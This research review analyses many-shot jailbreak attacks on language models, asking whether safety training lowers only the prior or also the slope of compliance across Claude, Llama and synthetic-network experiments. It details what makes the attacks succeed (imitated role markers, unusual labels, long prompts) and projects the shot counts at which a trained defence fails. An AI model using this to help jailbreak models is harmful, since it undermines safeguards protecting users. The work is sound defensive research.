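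If a model gives no harmful answers in 256 attempts, its log-odds of complying could be −20 or, at the usual 95% confidence level, as high as −4.4, which is a rate of about 1.2%. The same uncertainty arises near 100%. Log-odds of +5 and +10 correspond to rates of 99.3% and 99.995%. In 256 attempts, a model at +5 would refuse about twice, and a model at +10 would almost certainly never refuse.

Averages over many questions can mislead even in the middle of the range. A 50% success rate may mean that the model complies half the time on each question, or that it always complies with half of the questions and never with the rest.

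### A better measurement

The most useful quantity to record is the log-odds of complying versus refusing, measured separately for each question. This is simple for yes/no questions. Bigelow and colleagues read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model, so wording has little effect on the measurement.

Open-ended requests are harder to measure. Arora and colleagues began every harmful answer in their test set with the same short phrase and measured only the probability of that phrase. This leaves out the wording of the rest of the answer, but a model can begin a harmful answer in many other ways, and the examples in the prompt also teach it this opening. It would be better to compare the total probability of many compliant openings with that of many refusals. Sampling replies and judging whether they comply could then confirm the result at prompt lengths where neither compliance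 nor refusal is rare.

The measurements should start at zero shots, where only the prior has an effect, and continue past the crossover point if the context window allows. A short stretch of a curve predicts the rest poorly. When Arora and colleagues fitted their four laws to complete curves from small networks trained on artificial data, the average errors were all between 0.027 and 0.028. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the remainder, the errors ranged from 0.049 for the Bayesian law to 0.114 for the bounded power law.

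Measuring performance on a harmless task before and after training, with the same numbers of examples, makes the results easier to interpret. Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model 1 to 64 examples and no instructions, and it had to infer that it should label each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. If training weakened in-context learning in general, performance on such a task would fall. The log-odds on a harmless task can also help detect sharpening. If the evidence weight grew by the same factor there as in the attack, the likely cause would be a general change in temperature.

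With data like these, researchers could test directly whether a change of prior is enough. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) ran such a test on a harmless problem. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words produced by random walks on two hidden networks, a grid and a ring, and measured how often it predicted a word that could come next. One version of their formula allowed only the prior to differ between the grid and the ring. The other also gave each network its own evidence weight, discount α and maximum accuracy. The second version did decisively better, even after a penalty for its three extra constants. Part of that advantage may come from the separate maximum accuracies, so the result does not show that the evidence weights differed.

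The equivalent test for a safety-trained model would fit the curves from before and after training together, first letting only b change and then letting γ and α change as well. Any limit on how often the model complies would have to be the same in both versions.

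## Does ordinary safety training change the slope?

Ordinary safety training uses normal conversations, some of which include a harmful request that the model learns to refuse, but no many-shot attacks. If this training lowered the slope as well as the starting point, enough of it might defeat the attack. Anil and colleagues tested this on snapshots of a model in training, and Arora and colleagues tested it on small networks whose training data they controlled completely. Both groups concluded that the training mainly moves the starting point. Their evidence is fairly good for light training but much weaker for heavy training.

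### Snapshots of a model in training

Anil and colleagues compared five snapshots from supervised fine-tuning, starting a tenth of the way through, and five from reinforcement learning. Each prompt contained examples of an assistant insulting its user, followed by a harmless question, and they recorded the NLL of an insulting answer. They made the same measurement for deceptive requests on three snapshots from reinforcement learning. They fitted the power law NLL = C·N^(−s) + K0 to the results from each snapshot.

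The intercept, log C, rose as training went on, most sharply during reinforcement learning, so the harmful answer became less likely. (One figure caption in the paper describes the intercept as decreasing, but the plots and the main text show it rising.) The exponent s did not fall, and K0 did not shift significantly. The researchers infer that more of the same training would delay the attack but not stop it at every length.

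Tests on a finished model fit this conclusion. A separate part of the team, using its own code, tried the attack on Claude 2.0 with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for comparing jailbreaks. Prompts with 128 shots succeeded 31% of the time. In HarmBench's own results, Claude 2.0 was one of the most resistant models, and the best attack against it succeeded 2% of the time.

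Anil and colleagues found that replacing the usual user and assistant labels in the prompt also changed the intercept substantially but hardly changed the slope. The unusual formats seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used only the standard one. Some of the protection may therefore depend on the conversation's format, which a single number b for the prior would not capture.

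The main weakness of the snapshot experiment is that the answers are long, so s mainly measures how quickly the model learns their wording from the examples. Training could have made the model's willingness to comply less sensitive to each example without visibly changing s. The curves therefore provide no evidence that training taught the model to discount the examples, but they don't rule it out.

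### Larger models learn faster from the examples

The same paper's comparison of model sizes does not have this problem. Anil and colleagues attacked five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, and fitted a power law to each. The larger models had larger exponents and tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability of the harmful answer.

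The NLLs in this comparison are mostly between 0.1 and 1, so the answers are almost certainly very short, and their wording cannot explain the difference in slope. In that range, the log-odds of the harmful answer are roughly s·log N − log C, so each doubling of the number of shots adds more to the log-odds when s is larger.

If evidence has more effect on a larger model, the same prior protects that model less, and training would have to lower the prior further to keep the crossover point in the same place.

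The pattern doesn't hold for every task. On an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues fitted a law with one exponent for all model sizes. Under this law, a larger model starts from a lower NLL but learns from the examples at the same rate. The law fit the results well on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, which contains school math problems. It failed on the psychopathy questions, the closest of the three tasks to an attack.

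Extending the trend to today's largest models would be risky. According to the review *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), most studies of how safety changes with model size compare only two to five sizes or mix model families, and many stop at 70 billion parameters. Some of the trends it covers reverse as models grow.

### Fine-tuning on one source out of five

Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether training changes a model's prior over behaviours or its knowledge of them. They used artificial text for which they knew the true prior. The text came from five hidden Markov models, the type of source that Xie and colleagues had used. The five sources shared a vocabulary of 50 tokens but had different statistical patterns. Each document came from one source, and all five sources were equally common.

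The researchers trained networks with 3 to 16 layers on this text, then showed them prompts made of short sequences from a single source. As the number of sequences grew, a network could identify the source and predict the last token of each sequence more accurately. The Bayesian law fitted to these accuracy curves correctly gave roughly equal priors for the five sources.

As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers then fine-tuned each network on text from only one of the five sources. That source represented good behaviour, and the other four represented behaviours to be suppressed. The amount of fine-tuning text ranged from 1% to 100% of the amount in five passes through the pretraining data.

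A little fine-tuning barely changed the fitted prior, but past a certain amount the prior jumped to the favoured source. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before this happened. In an earlier set of runs, every network made the same number of passes through the data, which left the small ones undertrained and exaggerated the effect of size. The main experiments gave all sizes about the same amount of computing, and the effect of size remained.

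Fine-tuning also lowered the per-example probabilities for the four unwanted sources. These probabilities measure how well a network predicts a source once it has identified it. Arora and colleagues say that smaller amounts of training change the prior strongly but leave knowledge of each source intact. However, they report that the per-example probabilities changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning in networks of every size, while the prior moved much more slowly in the larger ones. So a larger network might start to lose its knowledge of the unwanted sources before its prior has moved far.

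A loss of knowledge does lower the slope. In the Bayesian law the slope is K·log(P⁺/P⁻), and losing knowledge reduces P⁺, the per-example probability of the unwanted behaviour. With K = 1 and P⁻ = 0.3, reducing P⁺ from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers the contribution of each example from 1.10 to 0.41. It also limits the probability of the behaviour to 45%, however long the prompt is.

But the network has become worse at what the examples demonstrate, rather than learning to discount them. For a chat model, this would mean losing the ability to write harmful text. That could be useful when the text is a set of dangerous instructions, but it would hardly help with a yes/no question about the model's character. It would also make the model worse at legitimate tasks that need the same knowledge, such as labelling abusive comments for a moderator.

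### Why preference optimisation did more damage

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The preferred text came from the favoured source and the rejected text from one of the other four. DPO needed very little data to suppress the other four so thoroughly that examples in the prompt could not restore them. With enough training, though, predictions for the favoured source got worse too.

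The objective allows this because it rewards only the ratio between the two texts' probabilities. Suppose the preferred text starts with a probability of 0.5 and the rejected text with 0.1, a ratio of 5. If training lowers these to 0.25 and 0.001, the ratio rises to 250. This is a large improvement under the DPO objective, although the preferred text is now half as likely as before.

All the fitted curves also became less accurate. For the four laws the researchers compared, the average error was about 0.03 after pretraining, 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning and between 0.083 and 0.085 after DPO. Part of this increase may come from dividing the error by the average measured probability, since the same miss counts for more once training has made the correct tokens less likely. In the runs with undertrained small networks, the average error after DPO reached the tens of thousands, presumably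 because some measured probabilities had fallen almost to zero.

The law fits badly after heavy DPO, so its constants are a poor guide to what training changed. We can say that the networks learned less from the examples, but not how much of this came from the prior, the efficiency K or the per-example probabilities.

Real safety training is unlikely to be this destructive. Developers mix refusals with many other tasks and check that the model still performs well, whereas these networks were trained on one source against four others. The experiment does show that training can change more than the prior, and that a model may resist examples only because training has damaged it.

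### Llama before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues tested whether the same holds for a real model by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has had only pretraining, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the finished chat model. They filled long prompts with examples from six tests. One used harmful requests from HarmBench, three used yes/no questions about machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and two measured ordinary ability.

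According to the fitted Bayesian law, the Instruct model had a lower prior on all four types of unsafe behaviour. But its posterior, the probability of the unsafe hypothesis after the examples, still rose until it levelled off near its maximum. Arora and colleagues take this as further evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior" without changing the model's knowledge of the behaviour. They suggest this may be because developers use so little compute for this stage compared with pretraining.

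The other fitted constants do not support such a strong claim. The table gives the efficiency K and the per-example probability P⁺ for the unsafe tests. The law has two values of P⁺ for each personality test, so the table shows their range.

| Test | K, Base | K, Instruct | P⁺, Base | P⁺, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
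| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

Training changed more than the prior, because otherwise the columns for Base and Instruct would match. From Base to Instruct, K fell by more than half on the personality tests and more than doubled on the harmful requests, while P⁺ moved the opposite way in both cases.

We still can't tell whether the slope changed, because it also depends on P⁻, which the researchers do not report. On the psychopathy test, if P⁻ were 0.4 in the Base model, each example would add about 0.06 to the log-odds. In the Instruct model, each example would add 0.04 if P⁻ were 0.5, but 0.19 if P⁻ were 0.05. A chat model that confidently gives the harmless answer would have a low P⁻, so each example of the opposite answer would be strong evidence that the text is about a different character. The slope could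 therefore have risen even though K fell.

The figures for harmful requests are the least reliable. For the Instruct model, the law's average error was 0.19 on this test, compared with 0.015 to 0.024 on the personality tests. P⁺ may also have fallen either because the Instruct model became less willing to comply or because it complied without using the one opening phrase that the test measured.

The two models also differ in much more than safety training. Post-training taught the Instruct model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and its in-context learning was generally better than the Base model's, except on the harmful requests. The Base model's performance got worse in very long prompts. Any of these differences could affect the fitted constants.

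The comparison shows that ordinary post-training lowered the starting point but did not stop the examples from overcoming it. It is reasonable to say that light training mainly changed the prior, both in the artificial networks and in Llama. That summary fits heavy training less well, because the artificial networks also lost knowledge of the behaviours.

It is hard to say which of these cases current models resemble. InstructGPT's training after pretraining used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining itself. That is a small proportion compared with these experiments, but developers now devote a larger share of compute to reinforcement learning. Much of the increase goes to tasks such as mathematics and programming, and it isn't clear how this affects a model's response to harmful examples.

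### A switch that the examples turn off

One possible reason ordinary training leaves the attack working is that it changes so little inside the model. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied supervised safety training, DPO and unlearning (training a model to make unwanted answers less likely) on small networks and artificial instructions. They made similar measurements on Llama models where they could.

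All three methods changed the weights only slightly. The change mainly affected inputs that the network treated as unsafe, pushing their internal representations into directions that the next set of weights maps to zero. It had little effect on safe inputs. A successful jailbreak produced a representation close to those of safe inputs, so the change did not block it.

Jain and colleagues did not test many-shot attacks, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that adding shots gradually moved the representation of a harmful question towards the region of benign ones. If both findings apply to the same model, safety training creates a response that harmful-looking requests trigger, and a long run of examples gradually turns that response off.

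If the examples gradually undo the effect of safety training, the slope would be steeper than with a fixed prior. Suppose that before safety training a model starts at log-odds of −2 and each shot adds 0.1, so that it reaches +6 after 80 shots. Safety training then lowers the starting point by 8, but the examples undo this reduction evenly until none of it is left at 80 shots. The trained model goes from −10 to +6 over those 80 shots, which is a gain of 0.2 per shot, twice the original slope.

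The snapshot curves are compatible with this, because when log C rises and s stays the same, each added shot lowers the NLL by more than before.

### Has anyone repeated this on newer models?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the snapshot experiment by running many-shot attacks at successive stages of ordinary safety training. Bigelow and colleagues reproduced the attack's learning curves on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fitted their formula to other finished chat models, but did not compare those models with their earlier stages.

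In the nearest recent work, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests how well OLMo-2-7B, an openly released model, recalls information from its prompt at four stages of training. The base model failed 194 times in 400. Failures fell to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. Ordinary training made this model better at using its context, so post-training can change in-context learning considerably. The task was harmless, however, and the result does not show how the model would treat harmful examples.

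The effect of further reinforcement learning may depend on the task. In a related model trained by reinforcement learning on programming alone, recall when tracking ten items fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 training steps.

A new study should use several training runs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave each of 75 one-billion-parameter base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts avoided a refusal from each resulting model. These rates had a correlation of 0.98 between two models built on the same base, but only 0.81 between models whose bases had seen the same pretraining data but started from different random seeds.

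The overall rate of successful jailbreaks also varied between models. The choice of pretraining data accounted for about half of this variation, the individual pretraining run for about a third, and the order of the safety examples for the rest.

Chang and colleagues measured refusals at a fixed prompt rather than slopes, so their figures can't be converted into an error margin for s or γ. Snapshots from one run at least share the same pretraining, but each model size needs its own pretraining run, so some of the difference between the Claude models could come from chance variation between runs.

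## Does training on many-shot attacks change the slope?

Ordinary safety training leaves a model open to invented exchanges, so two groups tried training models on such exchanges to teach them not to go along. Anil and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the intercept of the log-log line rose but the slope stayed the same. When Ackerman and Panickssery trained a small Llama model, however, the slope fell to about zero in most of their tests.

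### Benign replies after one to ten shots

Anil and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning. Each training prompt contained 1 to 10 examples and a final question. The example questions, example answers and final question could each be benign or harmful, and the model trained on a benign final answer in all eight combinations. A model that learned this perfectly would give a benign answer whatever the examples showed. The researchers tested snapshots of the model on prompts with 1 to 30 examples, with the last snapshot taken after more than a billion tokens of training.

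On the attacks, the NLL of the harmful answer rose as training went on, but the exponent s hardly changed. This was true whether the examples showed harmful answers to harmful requests or to innocent questions.

For the reinforcement learning version, the team replaced the harmlessness prompts in its usual training mix with attacks of up to 10 shots. Training started from a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Attacks could still work on this model, so it would sometimes give harmful answers, which the reward model would penalize. Over 200 training steps, the intercept rose and the exponent again stayed the same. Using attacks for up to half of the prompt mix made no qualitative difference, and the floor K0 did not shift significantly in either type of training.

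The supervised model behaved differently when the examples showed benign answers. Before training, adding such examples made the next benign answer more likely. After enough training, the slope went to zero, meaning that adding examples had no effect. Anil and colleagues explain that the model had learned what benign answers look like, so the examples gave it no new information. A slope of zero can therefore mean that a model has already learned what the examples show, rather than that it discounts them.

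The model never trained on writing harmful answers, so it could still learn their wording from the prompt. Wording makes up most of the plotted NLLs, which run from roughly 250 to 310 nats for harmful requests. Suppose the NLL is 280 nats at one shot and s is 0.03. At 30 shots, the NLL has fallen by 27 nats. If 3 of those nats came from a growing willingness to comply, and training removed that part completely, s would drop only to 0.027, a change probably too small to notice on a plot of this type.

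With the same exponent and a 10% higher NLL at one shot, the NLL falls by 30 nats over 30 shots instead of 27. The trained model may therefore have responded more strongly to each example, but the extra 3 nats could also come from wording. As in the snapshot experiment, the unchanged exponent is weak evidence about how much each example still affected the decision to comply.

### Recovery replies after up to 65 shots

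Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one pass through about 4,000 examples. In the attack examples, an invented assistant answered harmful questions (8 to 49 shots) or insulted the user (8 to 65 shots). The real assistant then refused in the first case and answered politely in the second. Only this last reply counted towards the training loss. The other examples were everyday and scientific conversations, plus a small set of number-sequence puzzles that a model can solve only by learning from the examples in the prompt.

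Half of the attacks used Llama's real role markers. The other half placed the whole invented dialogue inside one user message, with made-up markers. A company that hosts a model can strip the real markers from anything a user types, and an attacker then has to imitate them.

The researchers tested attacks of 0 to 48 shots, with 100 final questions. Two of the four test sets, Harmful1 and Insults, contained unused examples from the same collections as the training attacks. The other two, Harmful2 and Harmful3, came from collections the model had not trained on. The table gives the slopes with confidence intervals. Each slope is the change in the logarithm of the average NLL per token when the number of shots doubles. The published figures are consistent with a base-10 logarithm, so dividing a slope by −0.30 gives the exponent s.

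| Test set | Untuned, imitated markers | Fine-tuned, real markers | Fine-tuned, imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022 ± 0.002 | −0.011 ± 0.002 | −0.013 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful2 | −0.003 ± 0.001 | +0.010 ± 0.001 | +0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007 ± 0.002 | +0.002 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 | +0.005 ± 0.001 |

Another version of the paper gives slopes of −0.056, −0.032, −0.036 and −0.057 for the untuned model with real markers on the four sets, in the same order. These seem to be slopes of the NLL itself, in nats per token, instead of its logarithm, so they can't go in the table. If so, the −0.056 for Harmful1 corresponds to about −0.026 in the table's units, and fine-tuning cut the slope by more than half.

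After fine-tuning, only Harmful1 kept a clear downward slope, with s at about 0.04. It is odd that the slope remained on a set related to the training data but not on the two unfamiliar sets. The intercepts (the heights of the lines at one shot) hardly moved. With imitated markers, the intercept rose by 0.05 on Harmful1 and changed by 0.03 or less on the others. This is the reverse of the pattern in the Claude models.

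A lower prior alone can flatten a log-log line, but it doesn't change the fall in nats between short and long prompts. On Harmful1 with imitated markers, the fall from 1 to 48 shots shrank from about 0.25 to about 0.19 nats per token. On the insults, a fall of about 0.39 became a rise of about 0.11. Neither a change of prior nor any positive evidence weight can turn a fall into a rise.

On Harmful2 with real markers, the fine-tuned model's NLL rose by about 0.18 nats per token between 1 and 48 shots. Over a 50-token answer that adds up to about 9 nats, which makes the answer several thousand times less likely. Wording complicates this result too, because the NLL should have fallen somewhat if the model had kept learning the style of harmful answers from the prompt. Either it stopped learning the style, or something else cancelled the gain, such as the model assigning more probability to a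 refusal as shots were added.

In a further experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also counted errors on the invented assistant's bad replies, after the first few shots, hoping to sharpen the model's distinction between invented and real turns. This flattened the slopes remarkably well, and the model's own replies still looked good, but they abandoned the method because the model might be learning to misbehave. The flattening could have the same cause as the flat line for benign answers in the Claude experiment. A model trained on bad replies can already predict how they are written, so further examples teach it less.

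### What the judges saw

Both models also wrote replies to the longest attack that fit, which was 48 shots, or 28 for Harmful3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. Where the judges' percentages differed, the table shows them as a range.

| Test set | Untuned, real markers | Fine-tuned, real markers | Untuned, imitated markers | Fine-tuned, imitated markers |
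|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 54–56% | 98% | 99% | 97–98% |
| Harmful2 | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful3 | 78–79% | 96% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% | 27–46% | 98–99% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the attack at this length. Stripping the real markers, without any training, also nearly eliminated it on the three harmful sets, but the untuned model still insulted users in more than half of its replies. The fine-tuned model also did well on Harmful1, even though some slope remained there.

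These percentages are the most convincing evidence that the training worked, but they don't show that it changed the slope. For insults with real markers, about 2% of the untuned model's replies were inappropriate with no examples (−3.9 in log-odds) and about 96% were at 48 shots (roughly +3.3), so the examples added about 7. If fine-tuning had lowered the prior by 8 without changing the slope, the log-odds at 48 shots would be −4.7, and about one reply in a hundred would be insulting, which is close to what the judges reported.

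Such a model would start from about −12 and should almost never misbehave without examples. The judges rejected 2 or 3 of the fine-tuned model's 100 zero-shot replies, but a few judging errors would explain that. The case for a change in slope therefore depends on the NLL curves.

### What the fine-tuned model could still do

Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether the training had damaged the model. On OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, they gave the fine-tuned and untuned models 200 toxic requests and 200 harmless ones that look toxic. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and at least as many of the toxic ones. On MT-Bench, where another model grades answers to open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model scored 7.73 and the untuned model 7.85. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.33 to 0.57, so a small loss is possible.

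Training did not seem to impair the model's ability to learn from harmless examples. On the parity task (labelling digits as odd or even), the two models performed almost identically. However, the training data included number-sequence puzzles to preserve this ability, and the parity task is similar to them. A task less like the training data would be a more informative test.

When the judges compared replies side by side in long conversations, they preferred the untuned model in 52% to 59% of cases after a series of ordinary exchanges, and the fine-tuned one in 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. After a series of harmful requests that the assistant had refused, the judges tended to prefer the fine-tuned model, whose refusals addressed the particular request and tried to be helpful. When they judged replies one at a time, they found the two models about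 equally acceptable in all these conversations.

None of these tests resembles the moderator's task of labelling abusive comments from examples. The parity task uses many examples, all of them inoffensive, and the OR-Bench requests look unpleasant but include no examples. A model that had learned to discount any long run of offensive text could pass both and still do badly on the moderator's task.

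### Why the experiments disagree

The amount of training can't explain the unchanged slope in the Claude models. With a context window of 8,192 tokens, about 4,000 examples come to at most 33 million tokens, and the last supervised Claude snapshot had trained on more than thirty times as many.

The range of the tests can't explain it either. The Llama tests went up to 48 shots and the supervised Claude tests up to 30, so most of the range overlaps, and a line that is flat to 48 shots is also flat to 30. (Neither range says much about attacks with hundreds of shots.)

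Dividing the NLL by the number of tokens also makes too little difference. It gives short answers more weight, so it can change the log-log slope only when answers differ in length. It's hard to see how that could turn a steady fall into a rise on Harmful2.

The number of shots in training is a more promising explanation, though not in its most obvious form, in which the Claude models resist attacks of up to 10 shots, as in training, and fail beyond that. The fitted exponent hardly changed, so the slope seems to have survived even at the lengths that the model trained on. If training had flattened the curve only from 1 to 10 shots, the exponent would have dropped by roughly two-thirds, because that range covers about two-thirds of the distance from 1 to 30 shots on a logarithmic axis.

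Short attacks may instead have caused too few mistakes for training to correct. At 8 shots, the finished Claude 2.0 model gave harmful answers to at most about 1% of harmful requests, although it already insulted users about half the time. If the starting model in the supervised run was similar, it would already have refused most of the harmful requests it was being trained to refuse. By contrast, the untuned Llama model failed on nearly half of the Harmful1 questions at 48 shots, so its training included many prompts on which the attack had succeeded.

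Recent theoretical work makes this explanation more plausible. Chen and colleagues argue that a many-shot attack works like a hidden round of malicious fine-tuning, with N harmful examples having the same effect as a series of training updates. If they are right, training on 65-shot attacks teaches a model to recover from a much larger shift than training on 10-shot attacks does.

Ackerman and Panickssery instead believe their slopes flattened because half of the attacks had imitated markers. They say that without those examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. A model that sees many different markers can't rely on one format to recognise an attack, so it may have to learn something more general about invented dialogues.

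Imitated markers alone are not enough, however. *Role embeddings*, an interim report on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar experiment on Llama 3 in which every training attack contained imitated markers. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples sometimes made the model more vulnerable to the insulting attacks, as measured by the NLL. The report suggests that style was partly responsible. Claude had written much of the training data, and its wording probably resembled that of the insulting answers in some ways, so a model that learned to write like Claude would also assign the insults a higher probability.

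Another difference is that the experiment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The comparison can't show whether LoRA changes only the intercept and full fine-tuning is needed to change the slope, because the experiment also had half as many examples and no attacks with real markers. Anil and colleagues don't mention using LoRA, and a billion tokens of training would have allowed large changes to a model that size either way.

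The main idea in *Role embeddings* was to mark every token with its author's role by adding one fixed vector to the model's internal representation of user text and another to that of assistant text. Combined with fine-tuning, this flattened the attack slopes more than fine-tuning alone did. It also flattened the slope on harmless number sequences, so part of the protection may have come from generally weaker in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery later also tried similar vectors, but their main results come from fine-tuning without them.

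The choice of model could matter as much as the training data. The two groups' results on imitated markers differ even for models without targeted training. Unusual labels made the attack more effective on Claude 2.0 but much weaker on Llama. Anil and colleagues examined their model's internal representations as it processed conversations whose role labels were unrelated words, such as the names of fruits. Within a few exchanges, the model had inferred from context which label marked which speaker, and its representations of the labels had aligned with the direction that separates real user labels from real assistant labels.

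Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their eight-billion-parameter model resists attacks with imitated markers partly because it is too weak to follow them. They expect stripping the markers to help less in larger models, so the defense would depend more on fine-tuning. But larger models tend to learn faster from harmful examples, so the same training would have to flatten a steeper slope.

The published results can't separate the effects of training attack length, variety of role markers and choice of model, because all three differed between the Claude and Llama experiments. Separating the first two on Llama would take little compute: one copy could be trained on attacks of 1 to 10 shots and another on longer attacks, each with and without imitated markers. Measuring the log-odds of complying, instead of the NLL of a fixed answer, would also show whether the slope that remained in Claude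 reflected willingness to comply in the first place.

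## Does the protection hold for attacks longer than those in training?

Ackerman and Panickssery tested their fine-tuned Llama model on attacks of at most 48 shots, and the training attacks had run to 49 or 65. The flat curves therefore cover only lengths the model was trained on. An attacker can use far more shots on models that accept longer prompts. The study kept its prompts within 8,192 tokens, whereas *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) lists limits of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5, 1 million for GPT-4.1-nano and 2 million for Grok 4 Fast. Anthropic describes its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 as staying focused over millions of tokens. At about 125 tokens per invented exchange, a million tokens hold about 8,000 shots.

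A model's log-odds of complying with an attack can stay flat up to 65 shots and rise afterwards. Suppose each shot, or invented exchange, adds 0.1 to the log-odds, and training has taught the model to subtract 0.1 for each exchange that looks like part of an attack. If the subtraction stops growing at 65 exchanges, because no training prompt required more, the log-odds stay level until then and afterwards climb by 0.1 per shot. A model that starts at −8 would reach even odds of complying at 145 shots. Tests of up to 48 shots would not distinguish this model from one that ignores the exchanges altogether.

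Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that longer attacks might restore the slope. They point out that Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope on larger models even with hundreds of shots. But those curves came from models that had not trained on many-shot attacks, so they are weak evidence of how a trained defence handles attacks longer than those in its training. Ackerman and Panickssery also suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem, which is plausible but untested.

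### A projected failure at 256 shots

Harmful1 was the only test set where a clear slope remained after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery extended the fitted line for this set until the NLL per token fell to 1.0, the level at which they think jailbreaks begin on it. They projected that the protection would run out at about 2^8, or 256, shots, which would take some 32,000 tokens. On their logarithmic scale, where an NLL of 1.0 is zero, the fine-tuned model was at 0.03 after 48 shots and lost 0.011 with each doubling. At that rate, it would reach zero after another 2.7 doublings, at about 320 shots. The confidence interval for the slope gives a range of roughly 240 to 480 shots.

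The threshold of 1.0 is much less certain than the slope. It comes from comparing two results for the untuned model. About 94% of its replies were appropriate after 4 shots with real role markers, and 99% were after 48 shots with imitated markers. But the judges accepted 92% to 95% of the untuned model's replies with no shots, so the attack had no visible effect yet at 4 shots. And the NLL at 48 shots with imitated markers was about 0.87, already below the threshold. The table repeats the projection with other thresholds.

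| Assumed threshold (NLL per token) | Untuned model's replies near that level | Shots needed against the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | about 94% appropriate | 320 |
| 0.87 | 99% appropriate (imitated markers) | 14,000 |
| 0.78 | 54–56% appropriate (real markers) | 325,000 |

The same measurements are consistent with the protection failing at a few hundred shots and with it holding for any prompt short enough for today's models to read. All three rows also assume that the line stays straight beyond 48 shots, which is itself in doubt. On the other three test sets, the slope was close to zero or positive, so this method would never predict a failure there.

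A direct test may well have been possible. Chen and colleagues used up to 256 shots to attack the same Llama model without the fine-tuning, so the model can almost certainly read more than 8,192 tokens.

### Short training against long suffixes

The evidence on length is better for a different type of attack, the adversarial suffix. This is a string of tokens, added after a harmful request, that a search program chooses to make the model answer the request. A longer suffix gives the search more tokens to choose and tends to work better. Adversarial training runs such a search against the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway, but the search takes more computation as the suffix gets longer. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that to resist suffixes of length M, it is enough to train on suffixes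 whose length grows with the square root of M.

The argument starts from a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each prompt contains N pairs of an input x and an output y = w·x, where w is a hidden set of weights, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The network has one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions. The attacker tries to make the prediction as wrong as possible by appending M more pairs and shifting each of their inputs by a distance of up to ε, without changing the outputs. Training minimises an upper bound on the error under the worst such attack with M_train pairs.

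With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, the trained model predicts

y = c · (average of x·y over the examples) · (new x), where c = 1 / [1 + 2/(N+M) + ε²M²/(N+M)²] and M = M_train

For N = 100 and no attack (ε = 0), c is about 0.98, so the prediction is nearly right. With ε = 3, training on 20 corrupted pairs lowers c to 0.79, and training on 50 lowers it to 0.50. The model becomes robust by giving less weight to everything in its prompt, which lowers the slope for honest examples as much as for corrupted ones. On a clean prompt, the model with c = 0.50 would give answers about half as large as they should be.

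For inputs with d dimensions, Fu and colleagues then prove that the error under an attack with M_test pairs is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O(·) leaves out constant factors. The last term stays the same if M_train grows with the square root of M_test. An attack four times as long therefore requires training suffixes only twice as long.

The result is a loose upper limit on the model's error. Before simplification, it contains a fixed term equal to four times the error of a model that ignores its prompt and always answers zero. So it can't show that the model still learns anything from its examples, only that errors don't grow drastically as attacks get longer. The proof also assumes that neither M_train nor M_test grows faster than N, the number of clean pairs.

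### Five models and their suffixes

Fu and colleagues trained six copies each of Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, one for each suffix length of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. They then attacked every copy with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests, which gave 48 success rates for each model and attack method.

When the test used the same search method as the training, the attack success rate rose with √M_test/M_train in all five models, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in testing and training. The correlations were above 0.7 (0.76 for Llama-3-8B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B). Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even for suffixes six times as long. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

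These results are good evidence that protection can extend well beyond the training length. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because the success rate would also correlate with M_test/M_train or any other quantity that rises with attack length and falls with training length.

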